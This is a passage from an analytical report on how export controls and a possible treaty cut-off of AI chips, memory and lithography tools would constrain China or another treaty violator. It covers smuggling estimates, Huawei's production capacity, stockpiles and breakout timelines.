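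In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that investigators in Operation Gatekeeper had exposed a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. In March 2026 the department charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers.

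Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, think the true scale is far larger. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server and cooling. They also find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 alone, more than four times the sum in the Super Micro case.

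SemiAnalysis's public evidence comes from customs statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of this gap is innocent, because Taiwan records the country it ships to and China records the country where the goods were made. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and SemiAnalysis argues that only AI servers cost that much. This is reasonable evidence of large-scale diversion, but weaker evidence for any particular total. The 1.5-gigawatt total also depends on private data that the firm sells.

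Renting chips was easier than smuggling them, and Chinese firms could mostly do it openly. Kok and colleagues quote an estimate from Hutong Research, an advisory firm, that data centres abroad supply about 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Together, the two estimates imply that Chinese firms can now use more than 3 million H100-equivalents in total, though the two groups of analysts may not have counted the same things.

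A treaty cut-off would affect rented and smuggled chips very differently. A supplier state can have a rented chip switched off, as the November rule was meant to do, but a smuggled chip is already in a Chinese data centre as part of the installed base. Better policing stops later shipments but doesn't recover chips already smuggled, so each year of poor enforcement before a violation permanently weakens the penalty for it.

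### Why the gap in models stayed so small

Chinese AI models have remained close to American ones despite the difference in hardware. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judged China to be at parity with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, although the G7 group was dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report, describes Chinese labs as "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

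It may seem odd that a country with a sixth or a seventh of the compute is only months behind. But the two figures fit together better than they appear to. AI developers get more chips every year and also learn to do more with each chip. If both improvements together multiply a leader's effective compute by some factor each year, then a follower's lag in time is roughly

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute).

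If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sevenfold gap equals about 10 months of growth, and a twelvefold gap about 13. Doubling any gap adds less than four months. If growth were only fourfold a year, the sevenfold gap would equal about 17 months.

The formula is crude because it assumes that both sides use the same share of their compute to train their best model and that the follower learns the leader's methods without delay. A country with less compute can narrow the lag by concentrating it on a few projects. But a state with a seventh of the chips can also run far fewer copies of a finished model, a disadvantage that comparisons between models don't measure.

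The formula suggests that cutting off a treaty violator's chip supply would give the other parties extra time, measured in months. It would not permanently keep the violator from reaching a given level of capability unless the violator's compute stopped growing and its methods stopped improving.

### Did the controls work?

People who favour the controls argue that they worked where governments enforced them. Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. He gives export controls a good part of the credit. On this view, DeepSeek's success came from chips that the early rules didn't cover, and later successes by Chinese labs owed a lot to smuggled and rented chips. China's quick distress in November 2026 would then be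 the result of closing one of the remaining loopholes.

The opposite view is that the controls achieved very little. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that three years of tightening restrictions on chips and lithography opened no durable gap, and that the gap narrowed, perhaps faster because the controls forced China to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient AI. As evidence of Chinese models' success, it cites their use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

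The OpenRouter figures are poor evidence of capability. Developers choose a model partly on price, and anyone may run an open-weight model, so competition between hosts keeps prices low. The claim that controls pushed China towards self-sufficiency is more plausible, but BIS noted in 2024 that Chinese leaders had pursued an independent chip industry for decades. The controls probably made this existing effort more urgent and gave Chinese toolmakers customers who might otherwise have bought abroad.

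The argument that the controls worked where they were enforced is also hard to test. The controls always had gaps, so supporters can attribute any Chinese success to the gaps and any Chinese shortage to the controls. They may be right, but almost nothing that happened before November 2026 could be evidence against them. Their argument is also only moderately reassuring about a treaty cut-off, because the governments that would enforce it are the ones that left the gaps.

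Neither side can reliably say what would have happened without the controls, because there is no comparison case in which China bought freely from Nvidia over the same four years. The compute gap between the two countries doesn't show this either, since it can widen when Americans build more as well as when China gets less. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats these as two halves of one strategy, with controls restricting China's supply while American industrial policy increases supply at home. A critic could reply that American companies would have built the data centres anyway for commercial reasons.

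China's government also caused some of the shortage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviewed chip sales to China. Even after that change, Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting cited by Kok and colleagues. That is more than half the number of chips Chinese firms were thought to be renting abroad. Attributing the whole shortage to US controls would therefore overstate their effect.

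How far the controls have set China back depends on how large the gap would have been without them, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the gap today is sevenfold and effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the gap would have been threefold without controls, they have set China back by a little over four months. If it would have been sixfold, because American firms outspent Chinese ones and Beijing preferred domestic chips, they have set China back by less than one month. In either case, an observer in 2026 would see the same sevenfold gap and the same Chinese models close behind.

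A better test has now started. If Washington enforces the November rule, Chinese firms will lose a supply they were counting on, on a known date, and their earlier plans are partly on record. If Chinese models fall from several months behind to a year or more behind during 2027 and 2028, the case for a cut-off would be much stronger. If they stay only several months behind, it would be hard to keep blaming gaps in the controls for their limited effect.

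### How far the test carries over

The controls were partial by design. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2024 that it had calibrated them to hit advanced chip production without significantly affecting global commercial supply chains. Officials who had caught a state breaking an AI treaty would presumably accept more disruption, and could refuse ordinary spare parts, immersion DUV machines and rented chips together. So a determined group of suppliers could probably withhold more than these controls have.

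The controls also came one at a time, which gave China years to prepare, although officials tried to make each step sudden. *Export Controls* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its first three rules into force before the public comment period ended, partly to prevent stockpiling. BIS said that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. But anyone who read the October 2022 rule could guess that more would follow, and the memory makers had four weeks' notice in December 2024.

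A treaty cut-off could come all at once, which would leave less time for last-minute buying. This advantage is limited because the violator decides when to cheat. A government planning a breakout could buy chips and parts for two years beforehand, and the suppliers would have no particular reason to refuse.

Wider international backing for a cutoff would probably make a bigger difference. Much of the leakage passed through countries that had not adopted the American policy and earned money from the trade. If Malaysia or Singapore had joined an AI treaty and then watched another member break it, its customs officers would have their own reason to look for diverted chips. Inspectors might also have counted the violator's chips before the treaty collapsed, so suppliers would know how large a stock they were trying to freeze. Under the controls in place since 2022, American officials were still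 asking Nvidia in December 2026 how many chips had gone to a single company.

The controls offer almost no evidence about deterrence. Washington imposed them because it feared what China's armed forces might do with advanced AI, and it published no conditions that China could meet to have them lifted. China therefore had no reason to change its conduct to avoid them. A treaty cut-off would depend on conduct, so a government might well refrain from cheating to avoid it, even if that government would have endured a cut-off that was coming anyway.

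The slow pace of enforcement is more worrying. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged the problem of rented chips in October 2023 but did not fix most of it until November 2026. A three-year delay may be tolerable in commercial competition, but a state in the middle of a breakout might need only a few months.

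## Estimating what a violator has stored and can make for itself

A state that expects a cut-off can reduce its effect by storing goods beforehand and continuing to make its own. Analysts estimate the stock by adding up several years of purchases, smuggling and home production, then subtracting what has worn out or already gone into finished products. They estimate output by finding the scarcest input, which limits how much the state can make. Most published work of this kind is about China, which has the world's second-largest stock of AI chips and is trying to build the whole supply chain at home.

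### Chips already in Chinese data centres

China's data centres hold both American and Chinese chips, which analysts usually convert into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software, which affect how much of that speed a developer gets in practice. Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, whose software is far less mature than Nvidia's.

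Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports a total of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision for June 2025, based on data released at a Chinese computing conference. An H100 delivers 989 teraflops at that precision, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. The market researcher IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028, or about 1.05 million and 2.8 million H100s.

Adding up supply gives a much larger number. Based on Epoch AI's production figures, Huawei's chips from 2025 and 2026 come to perhaps 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled Nvidia chips that Nanos and colleagues believe reached China would add about another million. Neither figure includes Nvidia's legal sales or chips made by smaller Chinese firms. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) estimates that one of those firms, Cambricon, shipped 142,000 chips in 2025. The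 estimates of rented compute in the previous section imply about 2.3 million H100-equivalents inside China. An estimate anywhere from 2 million to more than 3 million looks defensible for the end of 2026.

Counting chips by owner leaves gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder than finding their owners, and the facilities Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 percent of the world total.

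Analysts can learn a good deal about a site once they find it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when the land was cleared, using satellite images, company disclosures and a model of how much power its cooling equipment can support. Its estimate of the site's computing capacity rose from 41,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 to 81,000 in August, when a third building started up. Epoch AI expects 141,000 by early 2028. The site's computers can draw 170 megawatts and probably use Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips.

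Horinger could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months if every chip worked at its full rated speed, as the earlier examples assume. Huawei has reported getting about 30 percent of rated speed from a tuned training run on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips, according to Cunningham. At that rate, Horinger's run would take about 16 months.

### Stored memory, dies and machines

Chinese firms also stored parts for chips they had not yet made. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect, and assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei. Its estimate of what was left at the start of 2026 shows how quickly a factory can use up such a stock:

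- Huawei began with about 10.4 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each.
- An Ascend 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight. Epoch AI assumes that one finished package in five fails, which raises the real need to five and ten.
- In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which consumed 1.5 million and 6.1 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

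Memory smuggled during 2025 probably raised this to 430,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stock in 2026, so the 13 million stacks would have lasted about two years.

Huawei also stored logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. In 2024 it bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which hid the real customer. Those wafers are the main reason estimates of Ascend production in 2025 differ so widely. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that sources inside the US government put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 chips that year, while others projected 700,000 or more by including dies from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

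The higher figures are the right ones for counting the installed base, because a chip with a Taiwanese die runs as well as any other. The lower figure is a better guide to what China could have made in 2025 if a cut-off had already removed its foreign dies. The figure of 800,000 overstates China's independent capacity because it includes chips made from a stock of those dies.

Chipmaking machines last much longer than stored parts. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) estimate in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. A fab can use one for years if it can keep it repaired, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that Chinese fabs are already preparing to do without ASML's help by using independent engineers and grey-market parts. These machines probably weaken a cut-off lasting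 several years more than anything else China has stored, and unlike with stored memory, no one can calculate when they will run out.

### How long chips stay useful

A data-centre owner normally retires a chip when a newer one would do the same work more cheaply. After a cut-off there would be few newer ones to buy, so a violator would run its chips until they broke. Taking two invented failure rates, 77 percent of the chips would still work after five years if 5 percent failed each year, and 59 percent would if 10 percent did. Even at the higher rate, most of the stock would keep running for longer than a breakout is likely to take.

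Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because they age in a different sense, falling behind the better chips that rivals get. This matters in a long race, but less to a state that wants to reach a fixed level of capability, because improving methods let the same chips train better models each year.

The chips that could replace old foreign ones are also further behind in China than elsewhere. Huawei's current flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects no Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, until the Ascend 970 arrives at the end of 2028. On that forecast, a B200 in a Chinese warehouse today would outperform anything Huawei sells for about two more years.

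Stored components can go out of date sooner than finished chips. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 that uses HBM, needs a stack of at least 24 gigabytes in each of its four memory positions, so the 16-gigabyte stacks from 2024 are too small. Huawei can use them only if it keeps building the older 910C.

### Stockpiling as a warning

A government planning a violation would want to stock up before suppliers stopped selling, and if trade were open, it could buy finished chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, 3 million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. One year of large orders could therefore make up for several years of lost supply.

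Orders on that scale are hard to hide from the sellers, and a stockpile of memory would be nearly as hard to hide. To make 500,000 910Cs a year for three years, at ten stacks of memory each, Huawei would need 15 million stacks. That is more than all Chinese firms had collected by the end of 2024, and the three foreign makers would almost certainly notice orders that large.

Outsiders can also find traces of purchases made through intermediaries. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled HBM from the monthly accounts of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of diverting it. It counted revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM and divided that revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. A treaty agency with access to the makers' order books could make a much better estimate.

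It is harder to tell why a country is stockpiling. The Chinese firms that hoarded memory chips in 2024 were preparing for an American export rule, and any Chinese firm that remembers that rule has a sound commercial reason to hoard again. Even a large stock is therefore weak evidence that China plans to break a treaty. The evidence would be stronger if a state had enjoyed open trade for years and then suddenly bought far more than its data centres or packaging lines could use.

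Suppliers would do better to treat a large stock of chips as a problem whatever the buyer intends. They could slow deliveries until the buyer had installed the chips it already held. If they waited for proof of bad intent, the buyer would probably have built up its stock by then.

### What Huawei could still make

Huawei's output is a fair guide to the Chinese total, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute China produces. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The table divides these chips by the source of their memory, currently the scarcest input.

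| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | After a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT | Production could continue |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the 2024 stock and from smuggling | Production ends with the stock |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC | Production could continue |
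| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Depends on smuggling |

On these figures, Chinese memory supports about 990,000 chips a year. At half an H100 each, that is roughly 500,000 of Huawei's expected total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. So even without any foreign memory stacks, Huawei could add the equivalent of six Horingers in a year.

Most of those chips would be of limited use for a breakout. The 950PR's slower memory suits it to reading a user's prompt, and less to work that moves a lot of data, such as writing the answer. The 950DT is more versatile, but reports conflict on whether its memory is ready. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* repeats Korean reporting that CXMT is still testing HBM3, the generation the 950DT needs, and is unlikely to mass-produce it this year. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* repeats another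 Korean report that mass production starts this year and taller stacks will follow in 2027. SentiSense's *China's CXMT Starts Small-Scale HBM3E Production*, a stock-market summary and a weak source, reports that CXMT is already making small amounts of HBM3E, the next generation. If the first report is right, the 240,000 in the table is too high.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of the logic dies for the 950. It has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on DUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

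Huawei has partly adapted by making each die smaller. A bigger die is more likely to contain a defect, and the share of good dies falls exponentially with area:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²).

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so a smaller share of them work. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of phone chips of 137 square millimetres work, only 12 percent of dies of 800 square millimetres would. At the same defect rate, about 18 percent of the 910C's dies (665 square millimetres) would work, and 35 percent of the 950's (400 square millimetres). A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would yield over three times as many working ones. This helps explain how Chinese production could grow from roughly 200,000 chips in 2025 to several times that in 2026 without a better process, although each smaller die does less computation.

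Huawei's output is still very small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI compares Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 with Nvidia's 23 million. That is about 4 percent of Nvidia's output, in line with the estimate Anthropic cites, and Epoch AI considers 6 percent the upper limit. The estimate Anthropic cites shows Huawei falling to 2 percent in 2027. That could happen even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia makes more and faster chips each year.

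Comparing a violator's chip output with Nvidia's can mislead anyone judging a treaty penalty. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese memory alone. That would be roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output, but more than Huawei makes now with foreign help. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030 and still trail Nvidia badly. But a state that could make 12 million a year would have little reason to fear losing imports, unless it expected a long contest with the United States.

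The research firm Bernstein expects the shortage to end sooner, with Chinese production capacity exceeding total Chinese demand by 2028, according to Forkast. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the shortage to worsen because demand grows exponentially as models advance. Demand is a poor benchmark here because it depends on price and on how good the available chips are. A government in the middle of a breakout would also want far more chips than its companies had planned to buy.

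Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack two or more layers of logic on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it should arrive in 2030. Most of the machines for aligning and bonding the layers come from abroad and are outside current export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one important type, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Suppliers could still cut off these machines as a penalty, though how long that would remain effective depends on how many China has bought by then.

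### Chinese lithography

Chinese toolmakers won 35 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. They supplied over 40 percent of etching and deposition tools but only 18 percent of lithography tools, which were mostly for older kinds of chips.

China began producing its first immersion DUV machines this year. Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that took in teams from two Chinese lithography firms. The company reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, far fewer than ASML's roughly 130 a year. Potkin's source expects the machines to need further testing.

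These machines also depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on reporting by the *Financial Times*, says the leading Chinese design uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses come out of old ASML machines, the supply of those machines will limit production until a Chinese firm learns to make the lenses. A cut-off that covered parts and second-hand equipment would hurt this programme badly for now.

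Low and colleagues forecast when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, a much stricter test than printing a few working chips. Starting from ASML's history, they estimate the mid-2030s for immersion DUV machines capable of 7-nanometre production and the late 2030s for EUV. Others expect faster progress. UBS allows two to five years for immersion machines in volume. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully Chinese DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. Pre-commercial tools could still be many years from commercial use, since ASML had such EUV machines from 2006 but commercial production began only in 2019.

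Chinese engineers have a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that generates EUV light but, as of August 2026, had not exposed a wafer. Beijing wants it to produce chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that another developer has a 15-watt source with 90 percent domestic components. In October, Jo (2026) was still unconvinced in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

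An analyst quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* places China's EUV technology about where ASML's was 15 years before commercial production. At ASML's pace, China would reach that point in about 2041. It will probably get there sooner, because it has finished machines to copy and former ASML staff to hire.

### Large models trained on Chinese chips

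Chinese companies have already trained large models on Chinese chips. The clearest case is LongCat 2.0, which the delivery company Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham estimates the size of the run with a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion at a time, and it was trained on over 35 trillion tokens (fragments of text). These figures imply that training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and Cunningham thinks it lasted 33 days. Meituan reports that it never had to roll the run back to an earlier state.

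The same cluster would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in three or four days. It would need about nine years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A cut-off therefore can't stop China from breaking a treaty with a very low ceiling, even if suppliers imposed it years earlier. If the ceiling is high, losing foreign chips could make a violation much slower.

LongCat is weaker evidence that China could replace the cluster. Meituan said the chips it used had less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800, so Cunningham infers that they were 910Bs or something similar. Huawei built many 910Bs with stored foreign memory. The run does show that Chinese engineers can manage tens of thousands of Chinese-designed chips at once, and a cut-off would not take away that ability.

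Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek later optimised its V4 model for Ascend. Its founder reportedly told investors that it had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which Cunningham thinks could handle its current users and much of the later stages of training. The evidence doesn't show that these chips were used for the first and most compute-intensive stage.

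Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of China's new 950DT chips could repeat the main training run of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot AI, in about 49 days. The estimate ranges from 33 to 146 days, depending on breakdowns and efficiency. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could do it in around five days. The main run may be a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into developing a model, so a lab could need its cluster for most of a year.

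### Whether controls made China more self-reliant

If cutting off supplies makes a country produce its own, every use of the penalty weakens the next one. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) makes this argument about EUV, calling the blockade a catalyst. Rhodium Group also thinks the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market rose from 10 to 35 percent in the three years after those controls, which fits this view.

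Good evidence also suggests that Beijing would have tried to make its own chips anyway. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that this work began years before the AI boom. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* compares it with China's exclusion of Google in the 2010s, which helped domestic internet companies grow. Chinese officials have also discouraged imports that Washington allowed. In 2024 they issued energy-efficiency rules that technically barred new installations of Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with American law.

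The dates don't show whether export controls prompted China's EUV effort. StratNews Global's *China's Manhattan Project Targets Semiconductors*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation from December 2025, describes the EUV prototype as the result of a six-year government effort, which would have started in about 2019, three years before the big chip controls. But 2019 was also when the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China.

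Beijing would probably have paid for factories and research anyway, while the controls mainly changed what private companies bought. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because Chinese software is unstable and poorly documented. Many can no longer get them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports that Huawei sold $7.5 billion of AI processors in 2025 and that its 2026 forecast is based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Demanding customers find faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them, and subsidies can't easily replace that help.

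Bans on chipmaking machines have a more mixed effect than bans on chips. They give Chinese toolmakers customers, but they also hold back the fabs that would otherwise make more Ascend chips. Someone who accepts the catalyst argument about chips could therefore still favour withholding lithography machines.

A treaty cut-off would raise the same problem before anyone had broken the treaty, because a government that knows its chip supplies depend on good conduct has a reason to start making its own from the day it signs. Open trade in chips would reduce that incentive for private firms, which would mostly go back to Nvidia, but it would also let the state stockpile chips. Rhodium Group doubts that reopening sales would change Beijing's mind, and that seems right given the experience since 2022.

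### Signs that the penalty is expiring

The penalty weakens gradually against China as Chinese factories learn to replace one import after another. The first three lithography signs in the table come from Tom's Hardware, and the others follow from the estimates above.

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | Sign that the penalty is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese immersion DUV machines in use | First machines due at fabs for testing | A fab produces validated wafers, with published speed and yield |
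| Number of those machines | About 5 planned for 2026 | Close to 20 delivered in 2027 |
| EUV prototype | Produces light, no exposed wafer reported | A wafer exposed before 2028 |
| Foreign parts in Chinese machines | German lenses, Japanese components | Chinese optics in machines that fabs use every day |
| Ascend output without foreign memory | Stock from 2024 nearly gone | Output keeps rising in 2027 without more smuggling |
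| CXMT's HBM production | 30,000 wafers a month expected by the end of the year | 100,000 a month before 2028, with good yields |
| Choice of chips for frontier training | Leading labs still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for it | A lab that can get Nvidia chips uses Ascend for its main run |

Deliveries and teardowns are better evidence of what a country can make than announcements. In 2023 the Chinese toolmaker SMEE announced an immersion machine that no fab has used, and state media deleted a report of the machine's success soon after publishing it. Teardowns are harder to fake. When engineers opened Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, they found a Taiwanese die and Korean memory.

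Memory will probably give the earliest evidence of how much China can make for itself. The foreign stacks should be gone by the end of 2026, so the Ascend chips that Huawei ships in 2027 will depend on Chinese memory or on smuggling. If teardowns find mostly CXMT stacks and Huawei still ships well over a million chips, South Korea's threat to withhold memory will already have lost much of its force. Dutch and Japanese control over lithography would last longer, perhaps into the 2030s, but a cutoff would reduce fab output slowly.

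## Calculating the loss and comparing it with the prize

When its supply is cut off, a violator loses the chips it could have bought under the treaty, minus those it can still get after the treaty collapses. A government thinking about cheating would compare that loss with what it hopes to win, and would have to guess how likely inspectors are to find out in time. Nobody has reliable estimates of these quantities, but simple arithmetic shows which ones matter most.

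### What a treaty has to grant first

A state already under a chip embargo would lose little from another one. If China signed a treaty that left the present American limits on chip sales in place, then broke it and faced the same limits, it would lose little except access to chipmaking machines and their parts.

Suppliers therefore have to open trade before they can threaten to cut it off. Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage states to join the agreement they propose. Plan A would go much further. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, China would have 20 percent of the world's compute by 2040, up from 8 percent before the deal, and the United States would have 35 percent, down from 80 percent.

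China would then have a great deal to lose, but suppliers couldn't take back the chips they had already delivered.

A hypothetical state has 100 units of AI chips and makes 20 more each year. After two years it has 140 units under an embargo, or 220 if a treaty lets it import another 40 a year. It then attempts a breakout that takes 130 unit-years of computing, where a unit-year is one unit running for a year, and suppliers stop selling it chips on the first day. If it had been importing chips under the treaty, it finishes in just under 7 months, compared with about 10.5 months if it had been under embargo throughout. Two years of open trade give the state something to lose, but also cut the time the other parties have to respond by a third.

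Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, shares the worry about compute built up during a deal. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that countries should be able to destroy each other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. Cutting off chip supplies is much milder, so anyone relying on it would need another way to limit the stock of compute.

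The offer of access also appeals to some states more than others. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the incentives to join may be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next one. A state that is behind and short of chips gains a lot from open trade, while the United States, whose firms design most of the chips, gains almost nothing. A threat to cut off its access would therefore have to cover supplies it already gets without a treaty.

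### How fast the shortage grows

Now suppose the same state breaks the treaty on the day trade opens. It has 100 units and had expected to add 60 a year, 20 of them made at home. After the cut-off, it adds only those 20 a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that no chips wear out and all units are equally fast.

| Time since the cut-off | Stock with open trade | Stock after the cut-off | Shortfall | A project planned to take this long would take |
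|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 130 | 110 | 15% | 6.5 months |
| 1 year | 160 | 120 | 25% | 14 months |
| 3 years | 280 | 160 | 43% | About 4 years |

The last column assumes that the state uses its whole stock of chips for one project that needs a fixed amount of computing. The delay is smaller than the shortfall might suggest, because the project runs from the first day and the shortage builds up gradually. A six-month project would finish about two weeks late.

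Better methods could make up part of the loss. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, about three months of progress offsets a 25 percent shortfall, and six months offsets a 43 percent one. Their draft would restrict the research behind this progress, but a violator would presumably resume it.

The shortage would come much sooner if the violator rented some of its chips. If a third of the original 100 units were in foreign data centres, it would lose them at once and be 46 percent short after a year.

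Whether cutting off chip supplies would stop a breakout depends on how long the breakout takes. Estimates range from about a day to more than a decade, mostly because they are based on very different amounts of compute.

A secret project with few chips would be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A state using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. Scher and colleagues think a country might also need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure if governments dismantled existing chips and the supply chain. They chose instead to let existing chips stay in use, and they acknowledge the concern that this makes breakout times too short.

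In the fastest case, a state uses all the compute it has. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that countries a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because of the compute they had built in the meantime. In Forethought's arithmetic for this kind of claim, total compute under Plan A would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and by another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase is supposed to make the final stretch about five times as fast. A stretch that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks in 2033, and a day or less in 2040.

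In the invented example, a cut-off leaves the violator 1.5 percent short after two weeks and 3 percent short after a month, too small a loss to make any government give up a breakout.

A slow breakout can also turn into a fast one on the day inspectors discover it. The government can expel them, seize the data centres they were watching, and move its secret project there. If the project had been running on 1.5 percent of the country's chips, its compute would grow 67-fold. Nothing suppliers could withhold would offset that increase.

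These breakout times are all judgments about AI systems that don't exist yet. The short ones rest on the assumption that AI can do most AI research and that extra chips speed it up greatly. Forethought also considers whether, without a deal, a shortage of compute would prevent such rapid progress. If compute limits progress that much, a state with a modest stock would need years for a breakout, and losing imports would hurt it badly. Letting the stock grow would then also be more dangerous.

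### Gan's agreement game

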